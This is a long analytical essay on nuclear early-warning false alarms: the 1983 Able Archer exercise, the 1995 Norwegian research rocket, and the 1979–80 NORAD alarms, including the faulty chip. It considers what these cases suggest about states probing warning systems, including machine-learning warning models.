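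Crews were handling live weapons under time pressure during those days, and some may never have loaded those weapons before. A crash, an explosion or an aircraft straying across the border could have been mistaken for the start of something larger. Soviet field commanders had no formal authority to use nuclear weapons on their own, but some may have been physically able to do so. Historians do not know how these officers understood their orders, and the Politburo's minutes would be little help in finding out.

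The other danger was an American counter-alert. Minter had the authority to raise the readiness of American air forces in Europe and was considering it. If he had, Soviet intelligence would have seen crews arming real aircraft at bases that were already simulating preparations for war. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts had predicted that the West would attack from State Orange, the NATO alert stage the exercise had reached when Perroots advised Minter. A real American alert would have been much stronger evidence of an attack than the exercise alone, and Soviet commanders might have raised their readiness further.

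The 1990 report called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The CIA's reply similarly noted that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences. Perroots set a high threshold for acting on weak evidence, which is consistent with the theory of warning when a false alarm is likely and a mistake would do serious harm. But his decision turned out well partly because he did not have the more frightening report about the 4th Air Army. Better intelligence would not necessarily have made the episode safer, unless it had also explained why the Soviets were on alert.

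Officials in Washington knew even less than Perroots. During the exercise, no edition of the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, mentioned it or the Soviet reaction. When the British ambassador later raised the danger, the State Department prepared a sceptical account to discourage the British. Some American officials suspected that Britain was using the episode to make Reagan soften his language. The department then gave NATO allies a version of the intelligence estimate that left out Able Archer, although these countries had taken part in the exercise.

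Reagan seems to have been unsure whether Soviet fears called for a response. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser at the time, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and saw no reason to change policy in either case. But in a diary entry a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on the Soviet preparations, he described the events as "really scary".

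### The fifteen missing pages

The State Department first published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021. The volume containing it disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without 15 pages about Able Archer. The missing pages contained the memorandum, the CIA's reply, McFarlane's recollections and long quotations from the 1990 report. Jones disclosed the removal in The Washington Post in November 2025 (*State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*).

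The department said it had removed the pages because the courts had ruled that the information could be withheld. It added that it had no obligation to tell the public. The National Security Archive, where Jones used to work, had asked the CIA for a copy of the original memorandum and sued when the agency refused. A federal judge found that the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure" and did not have to release the original. An appeals court agreed in 2024.

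This reason does not fully explain the removal. The case concerned the original memorandum, but the department also removed other records that were not at issue. The courts had ruled on whether the CIA must release a document, and the appeals court did not address removing a text that was already public. The Post compared the online volumes of the series with archived copies and found no other deletions, and the department said it knew of none.

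The removal is not evidence for or against a war scare, because a government may want to protect its methods of intercepting Soviet messages even if the messages were not alarming. Historians can still read the pages because the National Security Archive republished them the day after Jones's article appeared. But the pages are only a transcription with deletions, and historians cannot check it against the original or read the intercepts Perroots relied on.

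### How a probe would compare

Able Archer was much easier to interpret than a probe would be. NATO held it every year, the Warsaw Pact knew the script fairly well, and an East German spy was inside NATO headquarters. According to Heuser, Western officials assumed Moscow learned about such exercises almost as they happened, and thought this would prevent misunderstandings. A state that probed a warning system would probably want to keep its plans secret, so the target would lack the information that helped Soviet observers stay calm.

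Soviet officers also had more time during the exercise than a missile-warning crew might have. The exercise lasted for days, so they could compare messages, photographs and reports from spies, while a warning crew might have minutes. Torigian raises a related doubt in *Article Review 1024* (2021), a broadly favourable review of Miles's work. If relations between the superpowers were less explosive than they seemed, or if the exercise was not very provocative, then the absence of war afterwards is weak evidence of how stable the nuclear balance was. A probe that set off missile-warning sensors would test that stability more severely.

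A probe would also have to resemble part of a real attack closely enough to produce a response, as the exercise's dummy warheads and imaginary alert phases did. Like the exercise, it might differ from what the target had seen before. Able Archer 83 used new message formats, and the owner of a warning model trained on earlier Able Archers could not have been sure how the model would classify them. Human listeners could compare an unfamiliar message with everything else they knew about the exercise, but a model could do so only if its designers had given it that information and it had learned to use it.

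Soviet forces reacted to Able Archer despite years of harmless exercises. According to the CIA's reply to Perroots, they responded more strongly even to routine NATO training between 1982 and 1984, as relations got worse. This fits the theory that suspicion can outweigh the tendency to discount repeated exercises, although the changes to the exercise may also have played a part. A state should not assume that a rival used to its probes will stay calm when relations are bad.

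A state that probes a warning system might also fail to see the effects. NATO had many sensors pointed at Eastern Europe, but it was slow to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, and it took a month to learn of the nuclear preparations in Poland. A state that saw no reaction might wrongly conclude that its probe had been harmless and try something bolder next time.

The risk of a counter-alert might be greater with a probe than it was in 1983. Perroots could guess why Soviet aircraft were on alert because NATO's exercise was under way. Few American officials had known about the secret flights that began in 1981, and governments would probably keep a probe of a warning model at least as secret. An officer who saw a rival's forces go on alert after such a probe might not know that his own side had provoked them, so he would have less reason to advise his commander to wait.

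## The Norwegian rocket of 1995: a launch that Russia suspected was a test

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, and a computer in the Russian warning system identified it as an American nuclear missile. The Russian military soon worked out that it posed no threat. Russian officials then suggested that somebody might have launched it to test their defences. They were wrong, but the incident is more relevant to probing than the 1983 NATO exercise, because it involved a real rocket and a missile-warning system whose crews had only minutes to judge it.

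### A rocket that looked like a Trident

The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, took off at 06:24 GMT (9:24 in Moscow) from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (1995). It climbed almost 1,500 kilometres on a path away from Russia and fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. The range had launched 606 research rockets before this one, but none as large, the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995).

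A warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected the rocket. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains what probably happened next. The radar's resolution was too low to measure the size of the rocket's stages, so it could determine only their positions and speeds. It detected only the third and fourth stages, which moved much like the first and second stages of a Trident missile. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the height and speed expected of a Trident. When a computer compared the rocket's track with those in its database, the best match was a Trident.

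This may be the closest public example of the kind of mistake a machine-learning warning model could make. The computer matched stored patterns and, as far as anyone has reported, did not learn from examples. But a model trained on Tridents and small research rockets might also misclassify a large research rocket. Adding the Norwegian launch to its training data as a harmless example might not solve the problem. If a large research rocket looks nearly the same as a Trident on radar, a model that learned to ignore the research rocket might also ignore the Trident.

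The crew could not settle the question either. General Anatoly Sokolov of the Russian warning forces recalled that civilian and military missiles look practically the same early in flight. He said the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres on a different path, which is far enough to reach Moscow. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes both Sokolov and Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system. Devyanin said the duty officers did not want to become scapegoats, as others had in 1987 after Mathias Rust, a German teenager, landed a light aircraft in Moscow's Red Square. They followed their instructions and reported the launch.

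### Why a single missile could be alarming

Russian planners feared that a large attack might begin with a single missile. A lone missile would normally be a reason to doubt that an attack was under way, because an attacker would need many to destroy Russia's nuclear forces. In the scenario they feared, an American submarine launches a Trident from the seas near Norway, and its warhead explodes high above the ground, causing electromagnetic interference that temporarily blinds Russian radars. The United States then launches many more missiles at Russian silos, and the radars fail to detect them.

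The first missile in such an attack would not need to fly towards a Russian city or base. The Norwegian rocket was on a path that looked suitable for a blinding explosion, so it was less reassuring that it was alone and heading north. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a related fear that the electromagnetic pulse from one explosion would disrupt the networks Russian leaders needed to give orders.

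Russia could use its satellites to partly check for a larger attack. Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that they still watched the missile fields in the continental United States around the clock and would have shown that no mass launch was under way. But in an interview for the American public television program Frontline, *bruce blair*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair said that Russia had almost no ability to monitor the oceans from space. It therefore depended heavily on ground radars to detect submarine missiles, and the explosion would blind those radars. The satellites also could not rule out a US attack planned for a few minutes later.

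The Russian scenario shows why a single missile launched to probe a warning system could cause alarm, even if the state that launched it assumed one missile was too small a threat to do so. The danger would be greatest if the rival planned to launch on warning, since it would have to decide whether to launch before its radars stopped working.

### How far the alarm went

In the most dramatic account, Frontline's *a close call*, the crew saw the rocket split into sections, as a Trident would when releasing its warheads, and thought the sections were heading for Moscow. A signal went to the three briefcases that connect the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to the nuclear command system. The military told submarine commanders to prepare for combat and warned other nuclear forces that a launch order might follow. The rocket fell into the sea eight minutes after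 the alarm began, two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

Other accounts are less alarming:

| Account | Highest point the alarm reached | Effect on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline's narrative | All three briefcases | Submarines and other forces prepared for a possible launch order |
| Bruce Blair | All three briefcases and an emergency conference | Some orders to raise readiness, but mobile missiles did not disperse |
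| Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat | President Boris Yeltsin's briefcase | The alert reportedly never reached launch crews |
| Pavel Podvig | Probably the command centre of the early-warning army | No step towards a launch |

The timing in the dramatic version does not fit well with other reports. A Russian source told the news agency Interfax that the rocket came down at 9:48. If the alarm began eight minutes before that, the rocket had already been flying for about 16 minutes and was probably on its way down. But the crew supposedly saw it separate into sections, which would have happened much earlier. The eight minutes may be the time the military took to decide that the rocket was harmless. Wright puts this at about ten minutes, while Yeltsin claimed that Russia knew within one minute where the rocket would land.

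Blair's account is more careful than the television narrative. He thought that officers convinced of a Trident attack would have sent mobile missiles out of their garages and had crews load warheads onto bombers, but they did neither. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a similar impression in 1996 when he told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

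The main evidence that the alarm reached Yeltsin is his own statement the next day. He said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time and had followed the rocket with his generals from beginning to end. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it. Podvig also cites evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

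That evidence is thin. Podvig's source for it is a 2014 message from Blair, who had described the activation of the briefcases as a fact in his television interview. Podvig's view has changed too. He wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* in 2005 that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, and that Russia had never officially disclosed the details. The available evidence supports the view that an alarm reached a command centre in Moscow, but Yeltsin's part is uncertain.

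### The notice that did not help

Norway had announced the launch in advance. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) published the Norwegian foreign ministry's letter to embassies in Oslo, dated 21 December 1994. A Norwegian diplomat in Moscow gave the same date after the incident, but a spokesman for Norway's defence ministry said that Norway had notified Russia on 14 December. The letter confirms the 21 December date, although the spokesman may have meant an earlier message.

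The letter announced three rockets that might fly on any morning between 15 January and 10 February. It named the Black Brant XII and mentioned its four stages, but did not give its size or maximum altitude. Most of the text gave coordinates for the areas of sea where the stages would fall, because the letter was partly a warning to ships. It told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no routine way to find out whether the Russian military had received the message.

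Norway also put a notice on the international air traffic control network. On the day of the launch, it broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies, but none of these notices was designed to reach a missile-warning crew.

On the day of the incident, a Russian government spokesman confirmed that Norway had fully informed Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. The message was therefore probably lost inside the Russian government. Chatham House reports one claim that the foreign ministry never passed it to the General Staff and another that it got lost in the post. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's statement.

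Officials may instead have received the letter and missed its importance. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggests that they may have taken it for another routine announcement from a range that had already launched hundreds of rockets, and not noticed that this one would be much bigger. If so, the crews misread the launch because officials had discounted the notice. A long run of harmless events can therefore cause a false alarm, as well as make people doubt a real alarm.

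### "Somebody perhaps decided to test us"

The public heard about the incident through a false report. At 4:15 that afternoon, more than six hours after the rocket had landed, a military source told Interfax that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile from northern Europe. The dollar rose briefly against the German mark. Interfax corrected the story within an hour. Russia had no missile defences in the area that could have shot anything down.

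Hours after the report was discredited, unnamed sources in the Russian Defence Ministry told Interfax that it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been meant to test Russia's warning radars. The next day, Yeltsin raised the same possibility. *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, in The Moscow Times, quotes him as saying, "Somebody perhaps decided to test us", because the media kept calling the Russian army weak. He added that the people behind the launch had not expected Russia to spot such a small rocket.

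Russian diplomats took a different position. Yury Fokin, the new ambassador to Norway, had already called the affair "nothing but a misunderstanding". A deputy foreign minister met the Norwegian ambassador twice, and by 3 February the two had also called it a misunderstanding and declared the matter closed. Russia made no official protest.

Yeltsin's version has obvious problems. The rocket was unusually large for the range and carried transmitters that made it easy to find, and a Russian scientist was visiting the range on launch day. These facts count against a secret attempt to evade the radars, but less against a test of how Russian crews would classify a large missile, since that test would need a visible rocket. The advance notice is better evidence that the launch was innocent, because a state trying to surprise the crews would have had little reason to announce it.

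Most experts also dismissed the idea at the time. Andrew Duncan of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Higgins that both sides had probed with aircraft during the Cold War, but he did not believe either had used missiles, because it was too dangerous. His opinion was informed but not based on secret records, which might show otherwise.

The Russian remarks are the most direct public evidence that officials of a nuclear power can mistake a harmless launch for a probe of its warning system. They do not show that a suspected probe made anyone expect an attack. All the known remarks came after the rocket had landed, and there is no evidence that the radar crews suspected a probe while it was in the air. It is also unclear whether Yeltsin believed the launch was a test. Calling it one let him suggest that Russia had passed, which was more flattering than blaming a lost letter.

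Soviet leaders had also called Flight 007 a deliberate probe, but with far more hostility. Russia probably reacted more mildly in 1995 largely because relations were better and nobody had died. A government that suspects a probe may protest, boast or let the matter drop, and its rival cannot rely on it to choose the mildest response.

If the launch had been a probe, Russian officials would have revealed some of the results. Yeltsin described how quickly the military had calculated the rocket's path, and Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, said that three stations had tracked it. But the officials probably exaggerated some details, and the report of an interception was false. A state that relied on these statements could have badly misjudged the warning system.

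### The dispute over the danger

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued that no leader had before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat, while able to order an immediate launch. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, includes both his judgement and an interview in which Podvig rated the danger at about 3 out of 10. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, saw no danger.

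Pry's claim depends heavily on the briefcase. If aides merely showed it to Yeltsin the next day, he never had to decide whether to launch. Sokov thought the alarm had reached the briefcase, but officers had assessed the situation and returned the system to normal within minutes. If he was right, an alarm can reach a president without bringing the country close to a launch.

The deeper disagreement is about what Russia would have done if officers had still been unsure. Blair believed that Russia relied on firing quickly, because most of its submarines were in port and most of its mobile missiles were in garages, where an attack could destroy them. On this view, the officers' eight minutes of confusion had used up most of the time available. He thought there had been a real risk of a mistaken launch, but could not say how large.

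Podvig replies that a single missile would not have triggered a launch under the procedures Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. In peacetime, Russian nuclear forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. Leaders must first send a "preliminary command", which activates the channels for transmitting the launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. A Soviet document shows that planners were prepared to lose most of their forces. They expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

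Podvig argues persuasively that Russia did not need to launch immediately. But much of the evidence concerns Soviet planning, and Blair was describing a Russia whose forces had since weakened. Podvig accepts that the system also made launch on warning technically possible. A preliminary command is not a launch order, but sending one by mistake would remove a safeguard at a bad moment. There is no evidence that Russian leaders sent one in 1995.

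If Podvig is right about Yeltsin, the incident is less frightening but also provides less evidence of how leaders behave. In one model of accidental nuclear war, it is the only known case of a leader facing a serious false alarm in calm times. Starting with every probability equally likely, the model gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch after such an alarm. Without this case, the average would return to one in two because the model would have no cases from which to estimate leaders' behaviour, not because leaders were more reckless.

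Several people had reasons to make the incident sound serious. The war in Chechnya was going badly and had damaged the Russian army's reputation. Two days after the launch, the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power. Kolesnikov said he hoped foreign observers who talked of military decline would take note. Rivalry between services may have mattered too. According to a 1997 article in *Izvestia*, some officers stood to lose control of missile defence under a proposal to transfer it to the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, and the incident gave them a chance to show Yeltsin their value.

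Russian defence officials had reason to play down the incident because they did not want to admit that their system had nearly failed, and the military insisted that it had worked as intended. In the West, Wright and Blair had reason to stress the danger because they used the incident to argue against keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. These motives do not prove any account false, but they are reason to give little weight to Yeltsin's uncorroborated claim as evidence that Russia nearly launched, or to Dvorkin's blanket denial as evidence that it did not.

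### One rocket in a calm year

The incident shows that one harmless rocket can trigger a false computer warning and alarm people ranked well above the radar crew, even when relations are good. Russia had agreed with the United States and Britain in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other, and had made a similar pledge with China. Wright believes the low tension helped Russian officers doubt that an attack was under way. The same warning would have been more believable in a crisis, and Blair thought even a domestic crisis in Russia could have made the incident far more dangerous.

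A single launch cannot show how crews would react to a series. The best available comparison is a Norwegian research rocket launched in January 1999. Russian sensors detected it, and a spokesman for the Strategic Missile Forces calmly confirmed the same day that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A “ROUTINE” EVENT THIS TIME*. The crews may have been calmer because they remembered 1995, because the notice reached them, or because the computers had improved. If familiarity made the difference, repeated probes might teach crews to discount a real Trident on a similar path. If the notice made the difference, crews may have remained just as alert to unannounced launches.

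Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995. Scientists can tell a warning crew everything about a launch without spoiling their experiment, but a state testing how the crew reacts to a surprise could not, because the notice would remove the surprise.

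## False alarms in service: what warning crews did with them

American warning centres handled thousands of odd signals in 1979 and 1980, so their records show how crews treat such signals from day to day, which a single research rocket cannot. A Senate inquiry published the counts. Nearly all the signals came from natural events, foreign launches, sensor adjustments or broken equipment. The records also show how officers responded when their screens showed a Soviet attack, and again when a very similar report appeared three days later.

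### Several conferences a day

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater carried out an inquiry after two false alarms in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explained that ambiguous data led four command posts to confer: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. These conferences had three levels.

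| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

A threat assessment conference also set off the first steps to protect American forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off.

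Officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The daily average rose from more than four to about twelve, an increase the senators did not explain. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig rounds the total to between 1,500 and 2,000 a year, which fits 1979 but is too low for 1980. NORAD could only guess that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, because nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980.

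In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed them because the tracks generally pointed in harmless directions. A single missile launched as a probe on a similar track would probably have been dismissed too. On a more threatening track, it would have been counted among the 78 possible threats. A rival could also have put false numbers on a screen, and the intrusion might have passed for an equipment fault and left no trace in the statistics.

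Older counts of false alarms are much lower. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that there had been only seven since 1960, and that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. Brzezinski was evidently counting only the serious cases. Yet three months later his military assistant, Colonel William Odom, reported in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that a computer error at a radar had caused the year's third threat assessment conference, which lasted seven minutes. Those three conferences and the four that Hart and Goldwater list make at least seven in two and a half years. In modeling accidental war, Marsh assumed about one a year, which probably understates how often alarms reached this level in the late 1970s.

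### Two alarms about a few missiles

Two of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 began with a real sensor detection. These two are the best guide to how American officers might have handled a probe that used a missile.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, who was on the call about the alert, described the incident the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a more urgent call including Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes,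 according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The officer was right, but investigators struggled to explain the alarm. Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that there was no evidence of a malfunction and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed a less likely cause. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. If the signal had been a probe, American officials would have had to decide how to respond long before they could identify it.

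On the night of 14 March 1980, the sensors detected real missiles. Soviet forces had launched two of them by Odom's account, or four by the senators', from near the Kuril Islands during training. Such launches were not unusual, but the area one of these missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, when they had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to hold it. He also recorded, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), that SAC had changed its readiness at 9:30, before the conference began. The president's airborne command post started to roll at 9:32.

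These cases suggest that a probe with one or two missiles would have caused a short, contained alarm in an ordinary week. The crews did not immediately dismiss either event, although they saw Soviet launches all year. They could wait because the apparent attack was so small and, in March, because the sensors soon showed where the missiles were going. Waiting would have been harder if a missile had still been heading for North America after five minutes.

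### Test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow fed the regular warning display. The false data also went automatically to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Brown described the response in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's crew could not tell at once that the attack was false, and properly began to alert others. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites, which were working normally, had detected none. Officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9,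 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's formal assessment.

By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. SAC's bombers did not respond. Brown found the episode reassuring overall, but he admitted mistakes in launching the aircraft.

Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, gives a more frightening version in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes in *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and calls off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski plans to telephone Carter. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and may have mixed up two alarms. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) places the November alarm during the working morning, but the June 1980 alarm came in the middle of the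 night.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tension between the superpowers was low at the time, which encouraged some scepticism from the start. The National Security Archive disagrees that tension was low, noting that relations had worsened over the previous year. In any case, the crews' main defence was to compare the display with the sensors.

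Brown assured Carter that this kind of accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But after months of tests, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault (Hartinger 1980).

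The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases in which test data passed for real data, both in March 1980. On 5 March, a radar still undergoing tests classified a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. NORAD held a display conference each time, but nobody alerted any forces. A general was monitoring both tests, and for the second, the organisers had notified all participants 72 hours in advance and set up a telephone link between them. The new precautions let crews recognise the test data immediately, though they had not kept it out of the system.

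The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the complaint reasonable and asked in a memorandum (State Department, 1979) whether Americans would not worry too if a Soviet false alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American planes or Brezhnev had read about them in the US press.

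### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

A minor false alarm preceded the next serious one. On 28 May 1980, 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's display for six seconds, and 9,000 appeared at the alternate command centre for about as long. Officers responded only by starting a technical investigation.

Six days later the false numbers lasted longer. Podvig pieced together the sequence from declassified documents and took many of the times from a NORAD talking paper by Captain Victor Budura, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The times below are Washington time and may be off by a minute or so.

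| Time | What the displays showed | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC: display clear | SAC had crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
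| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answered "no" |
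| 2:57 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

The satellites and radars never detected any missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see this because the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD. They also had reason to doubt the alarm because the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different attacks. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown wrote that duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

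SAC started the engines anyway because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes and destroy bombers on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Now that all the bombers waited on runways, Brown argued, their readiness had to rise on any warning, however unlikely it might later seem. Engines are also easy to shut down again, which helps to justify a low threshold for starting them.

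The later steps are harder to explain. The Pentagon moved up to a threat assessment conference nine minutes later, even though NORAD had already assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, since the conference automatically set off further precautions. As one of these, Pacific Command's plane took off, and it stayed in the air for hours after the alarm was over. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position, but an officer told its crew to wait.

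A failing computer chip worth 46 cents caused the June alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig points out that swapping zeros for twos does not quite explain the displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles. NORAD's crew were best placed to spot the error, but they couldn't see it because their own screens received the data by another route. After the alarms, NORAD changed the format so that test messages no longer looked like reports of zero missiles, which one wrong digit could turn into a report of an attack.

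### The same alarm three days later

To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration and installed software meant to catch the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the software did not immediately catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later, SAC's crews were again running to their aircraft and starting engines. SAC's instructions had not changed, and they did not allow for an alarm that officers had good reason to disbelieve. Podvig argues that somebody should have thought twice before sounding the klaxon, because by then everyone knew the system was producing false messages. He finds the delay that followed even harder to justify. NORAD said "no" after three and a half minutes and the conference ended after four, but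 SAC did not stand down until 17 minutes after the first display.

A faulty display is worthless as evidence, so it gave SAC no reason to start the engines, and the sensors gave none either. Still, SAC's caution is partly defensible. The fault did not make an attack less likely, and the officers could not be certain that it explained everything they saw. The false indications also continued for ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC ended its alert three minutes after they stopped.

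Officers who had room for judgement discounted the second alarm, on 6 June, while those following a fixed instruction repeated what they had done on 3 June. On 3 June, the Pentagon took 14 minutes from SAC's first false display to convene a conference, and then moved up to a threat assessment. On 6 June, it convened a display conference within two minutes and went no further. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's airborne command post did not move. Pacific Command's plane also stayed on the ground.

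The Pentagon then made some of this discounting official. According to Budura's paper, SAC would now wait to raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. The rule would have kept the bombers' engines off on both days in June. It also made SAC more dependent on those sensors and on NORAD, which could delay its response if an attack began by disabling them.

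### Worries about complacency and planted data

The day after the second June alarm, Defense Secretary Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should "not cause a real alarm to be ignored". He also wanted the corrections made with as little publicity as possible, so that neither Americans nor the Soviets would lose confidence in the system.

In November 1979, Shulman wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. He was complaining that officials had stopped worrying about false alarms, and he had no evidence that crews had stopped worrying about attacks. Both attitudes can develop from repeated harmless false alarms. A government that has survived many of them may conclude that its safeguards work, even though it has tested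 them only in calm conditions.

Sagan similarly argues that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape let defence officials avoid asking whether they had designed parts of the system badly. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before November 1979, but was refused for lack of funds. Sagan also thought officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

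Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews had decided that the data of 3 June were false. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system". They did not mention an adversary and may have been thinking of another random fault. Podvig reads the passage as describing what would now be called a cyberattack, in which an enemy plants false data until the warning system becomes useless.

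In Podvig's view, an enemy could use strange data as cover if crews treat such data as a fault. But crews trained to expect this trick would have to suspect that any fault was the start of an attack, and they would be less reassured by nonsensical numbers like those that reassured officers on 3 June. A peacetime intrusion that only tested the reaction could therefore do lasting damage if the victim discovered it, because crews would have to reconsider what a harmless fault looks like. The senators asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario but did not answer the question.

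### A suspected laser in 1975

In October and November 1975, intense infrared radiation from the western Soviet Union repeatedly illuminated American satellites that watched for missile launches, once for several hours. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported in December that American officials suspected a Soviet laser. A laser could dazzle the sensors and hide a launch, and a brief peacetime trial would show how well that worked.

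Later that month Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, said the cause was large fires along broken gas pipelines. Such fires are hot enough for an infrared sensor to detect and can burn for hours. The explanation is plausible, but the government also had a reason to prefer it. The arms control agreements of 1972 forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and critics were already accusing Moscow of cheating.

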